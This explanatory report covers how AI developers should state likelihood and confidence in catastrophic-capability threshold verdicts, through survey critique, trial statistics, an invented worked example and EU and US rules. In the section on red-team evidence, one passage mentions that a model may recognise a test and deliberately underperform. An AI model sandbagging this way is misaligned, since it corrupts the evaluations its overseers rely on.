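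Words can also sound like advice. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found, in the second of two experiments, that verbal probabilities conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers did the opposite. For example, 30 percent is "unlikely" on all three of the scales described earlier, but "It is unlikely that the model crosses the threshold" sounds like a reason to release it, while "There is a 30 percent chance that it crosses" sounds like a reason to wait. The decision belongs to the board, so the assessors should use the form that leaves it open.

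Budescu would keep the IPCC's words but redefine them to match ordinary use. When his team fitted new numerical ranges to American readers' answers and tested them on Australian and British readers, agreement rose from 26 percent to about 40 percent. Putting numbers in the sentence had about the same effect. But ordinary readers don't take "very unlikely" to mean anything as small as 1 percent, so ranges that match their intuitions would be least useful for the small chances that matter most with catastrophic weapons.

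### How much accuracy a band loses

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would succeed at about 30 percent. They told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, then ask whether a number contains more information than a word even if the reader understands the word perfectly.

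They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made about world events between 2011 and 2015, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They scored each forecast by the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 60 percent scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. They then rounded every forecast to the middle of a band and scored it again. The table shows how much worse the average score became.

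| Rounded to | All forecasters | Untrained, working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven US intelligence bands | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Three equal bands | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236% |
| Two equal bands | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562% |

Superforecasters were the top 2 percent of performers each year. Their losses look very large partly because their original errors were small. A forecast of 2 percent for something that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding it to the middle of the lowest of three bands, about 17 percent, raises the score to 0.028, which is 70 times as high but still a small error.

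Most people lose very little by using the seven US bands instead of exact numbers. If readers remembered what range each word covers, a developer could use the words and lose almost nothing. The main reason to prefer numbers to a good verbal scale is therefore that readers misunderstand the words.

Coarser language loses much more accuracy. Friedman and colleagues used three bands to represent analysts who state "low", "moderate" or "high" confidence instead of a probability, and two bands to represent phrases like "we believe", which indicate only that a claim is more likely true than not. Much of the wording in AI developers' reports is of these two kinds.

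The study has limits as a guide to capability verdicts. Its forecasters could learn from their mistakes because they found out what happened, on average 76 days later, but a developer may never find out whether its model could have helped to make a novel weapon. Friedman and colleagues expect that people can judge present facts at least as finely as future events, but had no data to test this.

Precision also helps less at the extremes unless the forecaster is good. When the researchers rounded forecasts to seven equal bands, rounding the most extreme ones made the average score worse but slightly improved the median, evidently because some ordinary forecasters had been overconfident. For superforecasters, both scores got much worse. An assessment team with no track record should be wary of reporting "1 percent".

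### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

Executives may worry that giving a range will make the company look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In a typical one, participants read that the UK had 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some also read a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". Others read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

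Across the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the figure by a small amount, 0.15 standard deviations, while the vague statement lowered it by 0.55. The range hardly changed trust in the people behind the figure, but the vague statement lowered it by 0.21 standard deviations. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers on the live BBC News website saw one of three versions of an article about unemployment. Those who saw the rate with a range, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", noticed the uncertainty but did not trust the figure or the statisticians measurably less.

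People with negative views of immigration trusted migration statistics less to begin with, but they reacted to a range in much the same way as everyone else. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) describes a growing body of research in which openness about uncertainty does not undermine credibility.

In one experiment, a range without a central figure lowered trust in the number, while a range with one had no detectable effect. Doubling or halving the width of the range did not change how uncertain people thought the figure was. Readers of a verdict may therefore not notice that "5 to 50 percent" reflects great uncertainty unless the writer explains this in the next sentence. Adding the word "estimated" to a figure did not make people see it as more uncertain either.

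The findings on trust may not apply to AI developers. A developer gains if its model falls short of a threshold, whereas government statisticians don't make money when unemployment is low. A suspicious reader might therefore take a wide range from a company as an attempt to avoid blame. The experiments also used ranges around a count or a rate, which are easier to picture than ranges around a probability.

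Collins and Mandel found that when a forecaster gave an event a low probability and it happened anyway, the forecaster lost less credibility by using numbers than by using words. When the event did not happen, forecasters who had used words were more credible. The format made no difference for high probabilities. So a developer that writes "5 percent" instead of describing the probability in words should lose less credibility if its verdict is wrong, but may look slightly less credible if it is right.

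### The argument about false precision

The oldest objection to numbers is that they look like measurements. The US National Intelligence Council wrote in 2007 that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". This is a serious worry for AI verdicts, because a reader who sees "12 percent" in a system card full of test scores may assume it came from a test.

Friedman and colleagues found that rounding made even untrained forecasters' scores worse, which weakens the claim that the extra detail is arbitrary. People also choose how precise to be. *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* reports experiments in which people were more likely to use words for uncertainty that came from their own lack of knowledge. Most of that preference disappeared when the researchers held the precision of the uncertainty constant, so people seem to have wanted vagueness more than words.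 A wide numerical range is also vague, and readers can see how vague it is.

Practice may also reduce the discomfort of using numbers. From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit put figures such as "1/10" next to its probability words. According to Wintle and colleagues, the official who ran the trial reported that analysts resisted at first, partly because numbers might look scientific, but later got used to them and paid more attention to their judgements. This is weak evidence because the official was describing his own reform, but it shows that a working office can use numbers for years.

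Another objection is that there is no agreed method for producing the number. One developer's 10 percent might be the median of eight assessors' answers, and another's might be the chief scientist's hunch. The experiments tested how people read probabilities and how accurate those probabilities were, but not how a company should arrive at them. Words have the same problem, though. Someone who picks "unlikely" from a scale has decided that the chance lies within a certain band, and the method behind that decision is just as obscure.

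Headlines are a harder problem, because a newspaper could turn "10 to 20 percent" into "one in five chance that AI can design a plague". None of these experiments tested how readers interpret a figure taken out of context. Words can be taken out of context too, as the coverage of Anthropic's "low" rating showed, but a number is more alarming and easier to quote. The developer can reduce the risk by putting the full claim, including who would be using the model and which safeguards would be missing, in the same sentence as the number, though an editor could still cut those details.

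Readers can distort a range even when the press reports it accurately. Mandel and Irwin cite research in which people interpreted ranges in line with their existing views. So someone who already fears AI will probably remember the 20 in "10 to 20 percent", while someone who wants the model released will probably remember the 10. Mandel and Irwin also cite work in which adding a best estimate reduced the variation between readers.

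Mandel and Irwin also raise a problem with printing words and numbers together. If a report calls a crossing "very unlikely (5–20%)", readers can't tell whether the range defines the phrase or is the developer's estimate for this model. The developer might believe the chance is 8–12%. Budescu would let IPCC authors narrow the printed range when they have good evidence, for instance "likely (65–75%)". That would solve most of the problem, and printing only the numbers would solve the rest.

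### When a language model reads or writes the verdict

Many people will read a verdict only in a summary written by a language model, and developers may use models to draft the report too. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number on 11 probability terms and compared the answers with a benchmark combining 20 studies of people. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5, are no longer the latest. As a group, the models ranked the terms in the same order as people do, and agreed closely with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

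The models assigned higher probabilities than people did to most of the other words. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 percent for models and 37 percent for people. The models also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher probabilities than people do. If a model means 25 percent when it writes "unlikely" and the reader takes it to mean 20, the reader is slightly too reassured. The gap may be a little larger for negative words than for positive ones, but Petridis and colleagues rightly treat that difference as only suggestive.

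Their other test is closer to what happens when a model summarises a report. They gave each model a number, asked it for a word, and later asked the same model what number the word meant. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was 4.5 points from the original number and Claude Opus 4.5's was 6.6 points away. Four small models were off by more than 26 points, worse than the 25 they would have scored by always answering "50". An error of 4.5 points is harmless for a 40 percent chance, but it could turn a 2 percent chance into 6 percent, which may call for a different decision.

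These tests used words without any context, and context can make models' readings less like people's. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem and colleagues, 2024) found that most models interpret uncertainty words much as people do. But as Petridis and colleagues recount, it also found that models gave the same word a higher probability when it accompanied a statement they took to be true, an effect much larger than in people. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that models' readings also diverged from people's in Chinese contexts and when the prompt involved gendered roles. A model's summary of "it is unlikely that the model crosses CB-2" might therefore depend on what the summarising model has learned about AI and biology, whereas it could simply copy a number.

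### A rule for threshold verdicts

The developer should put its own probability range, with a best estimate, in the same sentence as the verdict. The next sentence should explain where the range came from and, if it is wide, why. The developer may add a word for the probability, which should come from a named scale, fit the whole range and come after the number. The summary, the press release and any version that a language model writes should repeat these figures.

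Researchers have not tested any part of this on readers of AI reports, and the parts carry over from other fields with different degrees of safety:

- **Numbers in the sentence.** Thousands of readers of climate and intelligence statements did better with them. The trouble lies in the words, which are the same in AI reports, so this should carry over well.
- **Leaving out the word.** This rests mainly on Mandel and Irwin's experiment and on a medical study they cite, in which patients overestimated the risks of a cancer treatment more when words accompanied the figures. A developer that keeps the word probably does little harm.
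- **A best estimate with the range.** The support comes from experiments on official statistics and on how people interpret ranges in general. It seems likely to hold for a probability, but nobody has shown that it does for one this uncertain.
- **Little loss of trust.** This is the least certain part, because readers have more reason to doubt a company's verdict on its own product than a government's unemployment figures.
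- **Copying figures into machine-written summaries.** This follows from tests of single words. How faithfully current models copy ranges from a long risk report is a separate question, so a person should check.

A developer could fill some of these gaps with little effort. Anthropic, for example, could randomly split the employees who see its full risk reports into two equal groups. One group would read that a crossing is "very unlikely", and the other that its probability is "10 to 20 percent". Anthropic could then ask everyone what chance they think the assessors had in mind. Employees know more about AI than most readers do, so if the first group's answers varied widely, the public's would probably vary even more.

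## A worked example: from test results to a written verdict

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. The rating depended on Anthropic's verdict that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was not close to fully automating research. The company's tests no longer gave much support for this verdict. Opus 4.6 reached or came close to the top score on most tasks in one internal set of research problems. On another set it scored 0.613, but Anthropic needed a score below 0.6 to rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. The main evidence was therefore a survey of 16 technical staff.

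### What sixteen answers can show

The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Anthropic summarized the answers in its report: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

METR, which saw the questions, found that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1 percent had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45 percent. Five of the 16 employees at first chose a different answer. Anthropic messaged those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was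 clearly answering something different", and Anthropic's summary counted the missing answer as a no.

METR suggested it would be more accurate to say that one participant did not answer the question directly and that, after the follow-up, the other fifteen put the chance below 50 percent.

Eleven of the 16 employees thought from the start that the model would probably fall short, and four more said so when Anthropic asked again. Their answers are informative, but they don't show that the model's chance of meeting the threshold is very low. If all fifteen had put that chance at 40 percent, their answers would have been the same. A bigger survey would have had the same problem, since a thousand people choosing "below 50 percent" would not show how far below. METR therefore treated the small sample as a minor issue and the coarse answers as a significant one. It recommended adding an option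 such as "below 1 percent" or letting people enter any percentage.

The follow-up added a bias, because Anthropic went back only to people whose answers implied more risk. If one of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. METR read summaries of the conversations and saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but following up with everyone and publishing both sets of answers would still have been better. The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers, since its title named the safety level at stake and the key question sat under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

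METR also doubted the inference from the survey to the risk rating. An AI that ran every experiment while people chose the direction could speed up research enormously without replacing anyone entirely. Anthropic had also used research on AI as a stand-in for research in every other dangerous field. METR thought this was probably reasonable but needed an argument.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons that were not in Anthropic's report. METR had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and the model had been on public sale for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the evidence in the original report. Some of the outside evidence did not exist in February, so the report's first readers had only the weaker case to assess.

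Anthropic reported its next survey better. The LessWrong post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* quotes the April results for Mythos Preview. One of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic said it suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the participants, but it had not done so this time. Readers could therefore weigh the dissenting answers separately from the company's opinion of them.

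### Sixty failures in sixty trials

This invented case shows how to get from test results to a statement without these problems. A developer is assessing a new model, Dunlin, against a novel-weapons threshold like CB-2. Testers remove the model's safeguards and give it one attempt at each of 60 different planning projects, drawn at random from a large pool of harmless stand-ins for weapons work. An attempt counts as a success if specialists judge that a capable team could carry out the plan without further expert help. Dunlin fails all 60, though nine of its plans need only one correction.

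Dunlin's success rate may still be above zero. Doctors face the same problem with complications that have not happened yet. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the point to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed in 1983 that seeing no events does not show there is no risk. The usual remedy is to report the highest rate that the data allow.

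If the true success rate is p, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60. That is 55 percent for a rate of 1 percent, 16 percent for a rate of 3 percent, and 0.2 percent for a rate of 10 percent. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percent.

A good shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials, which here gives 5 percent. The "95 percent" means that if many developers calculated bounds this way, the true rate would be above the bound in at most 5 percent of cases.

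Tighter bounds require many more trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that excluding a rate of 1 percent at this standard takes 299 trials without a success. Excluding 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. Running that many trials is feasible for automated questions but not for plans that specialists have to read.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) turns this reasoning into a formal test. The developer first names a success rate that would be too high, then checks whether the results exclude it. If Dunlin's developer had named 5 percent, the 60 failures would have been just enough to exclude it. But a model with a true rate of 1 percent, well under the limit, has only a 55 percent chance of getting through 60 trials without a success, so the test would fail to clear almost half of such models.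 A developer should calculate this chance before testing, and the paper supplies curves for doing so. It also gives a procedure that checks the results as they come in and stops once they are clear enough, which needs up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability really is absent.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing several capabilities at once, because each extra test is another chance to clear a model wrongly. If Dunlin's developer made five such claims and wanted to keep the chance of any error at 5 percent, the simplest correction would allow 1 percent for each. The bound from 60 failures would then rise from 4.9 percent to 7.4 percent. When they applied their methods to published results, they found that several widely cited evaluations reporting that a capability was absent had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

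The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers had given Dunlin six projects and ten attempts at each, all ten attempts at a project might have failed for the same reason. In the worst case, that amounts to only six trials, and the bound rises to 39 percent. Published results often don't make clear whether the trials were independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results from several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, and the model had 30 attempts at each. Neither count can go straight into the formula. A "0%" reported without the number of trials is even less useful, because the reader also can't tell whether the developer rounded down.

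### Why 4.9 percent is not the chance of crossing

The bound applies to Dunlin's success rate on a single attempt at a project like those in the pool, whereas the threshold concerns whether Dunlin can replace a specialist. A model with a low success rate could still do that if its users can try repeatedly and recognise a good plan. At a rate of 2 percent, which is well within what the results allow, a team that made 100 independent attempts would have an 87 percent chance of at least one success.

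It also matters whether the team can save its progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a four-stage task in which testers start an AI agent ten times at each stage and it fails every time. The paper calculates how many further attempts the agent could make before this record no longer shows, with 97.5 percent confidence, that its chance of finishing the whole task is at most 1 percent. The number is at least 169 attempts at individual stages if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but 10 if it keeps the stages it has passed. A weapons team that keeps its notes and samples is closer to the second case.

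Even these figures assume that the agent's chance of success in real use is never higher than in the tests, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the tests do not check this. A team might have better tools, better prompts or an easier project. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) states formally that performance on one distribution of tasks gives no principled guarantee about performance on others. More trials from the same pool would tighten the 4.9 percent figure but would not provide that guarantee.

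To turn the result into a probability that Dunlin crosses the threshold, the developer also needs to know how a model that crosses it would have done on the same projects. Suppose an assessor gave Dunlin a 20 percent chance of crossing before the tests and expects a model that falls short to succeed 1 percent of the time. The table shows the probability of crossing that this assessor should assign after 60 failures.

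| Expected success rate of a model that crosses | Chance that it would fail all 60 | Chance that Dunlin crosses, given 60 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | 4.6% | 2% |
| 2% | 30% | 12% |
| 1% | 55% | 20% |

The bound is 4.9 percent in every row, but the result is nearly conclusive in the first row and uninformative in the last, because both kinds of model would do equally badly there.

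For this reason, Kaur argues that developers should look for tests that separate dangerous models from acceptable ones, rather than simply adding trials. If a red-team campaign would succeed 90 percent of the time against a dangerous model and 10 percent of the time against an acceptable one, a single failed campaign shifts the odds ninefold towards the model being acceptable. If a fixed set of prompts would draw harmful output from a dangerous model once in a thousand prompts and from an acceptable one half as often, the same shift would take about 4,400 clean results. Kaur also warns that a model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly. All 60 failures could then have the same cause, so another 60 would add little evidence.

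Dunlin's developer could find out roughly which row applies by giving the projects to human specialists. If they succeed half the time, a model able to replace them should have succeeded often, so 60 failures would be strong evidence that Dunlin can't replace them. If they succeed one time in 50, the projects are too hard for the failures to show much. The developer hasn't done this yet, so its assessors have to guess.

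### Five assessors

The developer gives all the evidence to five assessors and asks each to estimate the chance that Dunlin crosses the threshold. They can enter any percentage, and they answer separately before they discuss it. Their answers are 5, 10, 15, 15 and 30 percent.

The median and the mean are both 15 percent. If the most worried assessor had said 60 instead of 30, though, the mean would have risen to 21 while the median stayed at 15. A median on its own can therefore hide one expert's alarm, and with only five answers there is no reason not to publish them all. The range, from 5 to 30 percent, shows how much the assessors disagree. It isn't a confidence interval, because five colleagues who have read the same file can easily make the same mistake.

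The developer should also ask why the assessors disagree. The one who said 5 percent expects that a model able to replace a specialist would have produced several good plans. The one who said 30 percent thinks the testers never found the right prompts in their two weeks, so even a very capable model might have failed every time. More elicitation and a trial with human specialists could settle much of this disagreement, but another meeting probably would not.

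The developer can then choose a word to go with the numbers. Fifteen percent is "very unlikely" under US Directive 203 but "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. The US term stops at 20 percent, so it leaves out the assessor who said 30. The IPCC's term covers all five answers, and its breadth isn't a problem when the numbers come first. The developer therefore uses "unlikely" and says that the term comes from the IPCC's scale.

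The developer also needs to state a confidence level, and chooses low. Sixty trials is a reasonable number, but the evidence is limited because the trials were all of one kind, involved no laboratory work, and had no human comparison. Answers that differ sixfold also suggest medium agreement at best. The nine near misses lower confidence further, since UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, advises that confidence in an argument from inability should fall as test results approach the threshold. If all the model's plans had been hopeless, the score would still have been 0 out of 60, but it would have justified a firmer verdict.

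Last, the developer has to say what results would change its verdict. Before the tests began, it told an outside tester that it would not conclude that the model falls short if there were three or more successes out of 60. A model with a true success rate of 1 percent would reach three successes only about 2 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 10 percent would do so about 95 percent of the time. At a rate of 5 percent the figure is 58 percent, so the rule is unreliable for models between those extremes, but it is still far better than choosing a cutoff after seeing the results.

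### The statement

The developer's verdict could read:

> We judge that Dunlin does not cross our threshold for novel weapons, but we put the chance that it does at 15 percent ("unlikely" on the IPCC's scale), with a range of 5 to 30 percent. These figures are the median and full range of the estimates that five assessors gave separately after reading all the evidence (5, 10, 15, 15 and 30 percent). They apply to the version we plan to release, with its safeguards removed, used by a well-funded team with the tools and prompting methods known on 1 December. We have low confidence in the estimate because the evidence is weak. Dunlin failed all 60 of our planning projects, with one attempt at each, which suggests a success rate below 4.9 percent on single attempts at such projects (one-sided 95 percent bound). That rate is not the chance that Dunlin crosses the threshold. Nine of its plans needed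 only one correction, and the assessor who answered 30 percent believes that better prompting would have produced successes. We did no laboratory tests, and we don't yet know how often human specialists succeed at these projects. An outside tester will spend two more weeks on prompting and then run 60 new projects, with results due by 31 January. We will withdraw this verdict if Dunlin succeeds in three or more. We will also reassess it if human specialists succeed in fewer than one project in 20, because Dunlin's failures would then be weak evidence. Until then, as a precaution, we are applying the safeguards that we would use for a model that crosses the threshold.

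That is nearly 300 words, which is long for a summary. If the developer has to cut it, they should keep the first two sentences and the opening of the second paragraph. The 4.9 percent can move to the body of the report, since it is the figure readers are most likely to misuse.

### Three ways to get it wrong

The same results could easily have produced this sentence:

> Dunlin failed all 60 of our tests, so we are 95 percent confident that the chance of it crossing the threshold is below 5 percent.

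The arithmetic is right, but the developer has applied the bound to the wrong claim. The bound applies to a success rate on planning projects, not to the chance of crossing the threshold, which four of the five assessors put above 5 percent. The sentence is also more reassuring and sounds more scientific than the real verdict, so a busy executive might well prefer it.

Another version repeats the problem with Anthropic's survey:

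> None of our assessors believed that Dunlin crosses the threshold.

All five assessors think the model probably falls short. But the sentence would be just as true if each had put the chance of a crossing at 49 percent, and it presents an assessor who put that chance at nearly one in three as a supporter of the verdict. Readers also can't tell how many assessors there were or what the developer asked them.

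The third version sounds careful and is probably the hardest to spot:

> We have low confidence that Dunlin crosses the threshold. With our new safeguards in place, the risk is very low.

The developer uses "low confidence" to mean that its evidence is weak, but most people will read the first sentence as "it probably doesn't cross". The second sentence switches from what the model can do to what will happen once the filters are on. That sentence may be true, but none of the 60 trials tested the filters. Someone who reads both sentences quickly will think the developer found the model harmless, when it actually found an 85 percent chance that the model falls short of the threshold and decided not to rely on that estimate.

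### The record behind the verdict

To check the statement, an outsider needs a traceable account, which links the verdict in writing to the evidence and judgements behind it. The best available checklist for the testing part is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups. For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting a stated minimum and a full point for also giving the further details the standard asks for.

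STREAM grades how tests are reported, not the tests themselves, so a developer could get full marks for clearly reporting a bad test. Its first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks, graded by either people or models, but not red teaming or uplift trials. Dunlin's 60 projects are similar enough to such a benchmark that most of the criteria apply. The right-hand column shows what Dunlin's developer would have to record.

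| STREAM group | What the account of Dunlin would contain |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The attacker and weapon in question, why the projects are a fair stand-in, the rule about three successes and when the developer set it, and a sample project with dangerous details removed |
| Test construction and grading | The size of the pool, how the testers drew the 60 projects, who graded the plans and how often the graders agreed |
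| Elicitation | The exact version of the model, which safeguards were off, the tools and prompts, and the two weeks spent on prompting |
| Performance | 0 successes in 60, one attempt each, the 4.9 percent bound, the nine near misses, and any results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How human specialists did on the same projects, or why the developer has not tested them |
| Interpretation | How much each piece of evidence counted, what would have changed the verdict, how the model might improve within months, how long the team had to think about the results, and any disagreements |

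If a detail would help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues let the developer omit it from the public report, provided the developer shows it to an independent body and prints a statement from that body. Dunlin's developer could withhold the projects themselves in this way.

Small details of method can change what a score means. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to grade the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. In OpenAI's testing, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology exam in which the model picks one correct answer. The firm that wrote the exam later ran a harder form, in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that form, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. The easier form didn't show this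 improvement, so a reader who didn't know about the harder one would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

None of the three reports stated concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. I would most want a developer to meet this criterion, because it is easy to explain away an awkward result afterward. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer tells the British and American AI institutes in advance that it will move a model to a higher risk level if at least three of five conditions are met. These include scores above the human expert average on two or more benchmarks and an improvement of at least 30 percentage points in what novices can do. Outsiders can then compare the results with the rule.

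Complete records are rare for AI tests of any kind. EvalEval, which catalogues published AI test results, reports that only about 3 percent of the scores it lists come with full documentation of how the test was set up.

STREAM alone would not have prevented the trouble with Anthropic's survey. Under STREAM, developers should report disagreements about what the results mean, but it was not designed for staff surveys and doesn't cover how the company turned people's opinions into a verdict. In Dunlin's case, the step from "0 out of 60" to "15 percent" rested entirely on the judgment of five people. The account therefore also needs the exact question the developer put to them, the answer options, what each of them had read, and whether they work for the team that built the model. It should give their first answers, any later ones, and the reason for each change. If someone didn't answer, the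 account should say so and leave that person out of the count.

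## Reporting to regulators, boards and the public

Few people will read the whole statement about Dunlin. A regulator will want much more detail, a board will want to know what to do, and most of the public will see one sentence in a news story. The developer can change the length, order and technical detail for each audience, but should not change the verdict, the likelihood or the confidence, because somebody will eventually compare the versions.

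### The European code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, covers uncertainty in more detail than any other rules now in place. The Code is a voluntary tool for complying with the EU AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter must give the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market.

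Signatories have to estimate the probability and severity of harm, which differ from the chance that a model crosses a threshold. Suppose Dunlin's developer thinks that, if the model crosses the threshold, there is a 2 percent chance each year that a capable team will get past the safeguards and cause a catastrophe. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then 0.15 × 0.02 = 0.3 percent, and the assessors' range of 5 to 30 percent becomes 0.1 to 0.6 percent. These figures leave out any harm that Dunlin could do without crossing the threshold. The 2 percent and the 15 percent are both judgements, so the report should explain both.

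The Code allows companies to express the estimate in different ways. Its examples include a score such as "moderate", a grid that combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high", and a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros. A developer could therefore comply by writing "unlikely" without naming a scale. Percentages are much more useful to a regulator comparing several companies.

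Signatories must also decide whether the risk is acceptable. They define their own risk tiers by what a model can do, and at least one tier must be above the model's present level. They then apply a safety margin, which must allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability, and safeguards that people get around. The Code also mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", so a company that has never checked its old verdicts will struggle to set a good margin.

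Suppose a model reaches a tier if it scores 60 on some test, and the scores of a developer's three earlier models rose by 4, 7 and 12 points in the year after release as users found better prompts. To allow for the largest rise, the developer would treat any new model that scores 48 or more as though it had reached the tier. Precautionary classification is a less formal way to allow for such rises.

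The table sets some of the required contents of a Model Report beside what Dunlin's developer might write. All the figures are invented.

| The Model Report must contain | Dunlin's developer could write |
|---|---|
| An estimate of the probability and severity of harm | A 0.3 percent chance per year of a catastrophe (range 0.1 to 0.6 percent) |
| A comparison of the risk with safeguards and with the model's abilities fully drawn out | About 3 percent per year without safeguards, 0.3 percent with them |
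| Why the risk is acceptable, including the safety margin | We think Dunlin falls short, but we apply the safeguards for a model that crosses |
| Foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail | Three or more successes in 60 new projects, or a reliable way around our filters |
| Uncertainties about how people will use the model | Customers may connect it to biological design tools that we have not tested |
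| How the company decided to go ahead | Who decided, and what the outside testers told them |

The AI Office also receives at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection stops a company from showing only its favourite examples, but a sample of five can easily miss important results. If the developer drew five of Dunlin's 60 failed plans at random, there would be a 43 percent chance that the sample contained none of the nine near misses, and the regulator might conclude that the model never came close to succeeding. The Code partly deals with this by requiring companies to add any transcripts that materially inform the understanding of a risk, which clearly includes the near misses.

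A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version at once. The interim version must include the reasons for going ahead and the conditions under which those reasons would fail, but it need not include the test results. The regulator may therefore have a verdict without the evidence for it for up to three weeks, which makes a clear statement of confidence especially valuable.

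### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires less. Its main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million that train the largest models, according to the text in the legal database AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). When such a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It can publish these in a system card. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

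None of these duties mentions likelihood, confidence or uncertainty. A company could publish that a model "does not cross" a threshold, with no qualification, and still have summarised its results.

A developer also should not offer a verdict that a model is below a threshold as proof that the model poses no catastrophic risk under California law. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including expert-level help with a biological weapon. A model could fall well short of CB-2, which covers only novel weapons, and still pose such a risk.

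SB 53 affects how developers report uncertainty mainly by barring them from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this exemption among the late changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

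New York's RAISE Act is similar but not yet in force. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an agreed amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with one that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), so descriptions of the 2025 version are out of date.

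Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists what every developer under the Act must publish with a new model. The list includes the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, but not how sure the developer is that the model is safe. Here too, the main constraint is a ban on false or misleading statements. The penalty clause, as reprinted in a later New York State Senate bill, lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that on 17 November 2026 the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act.

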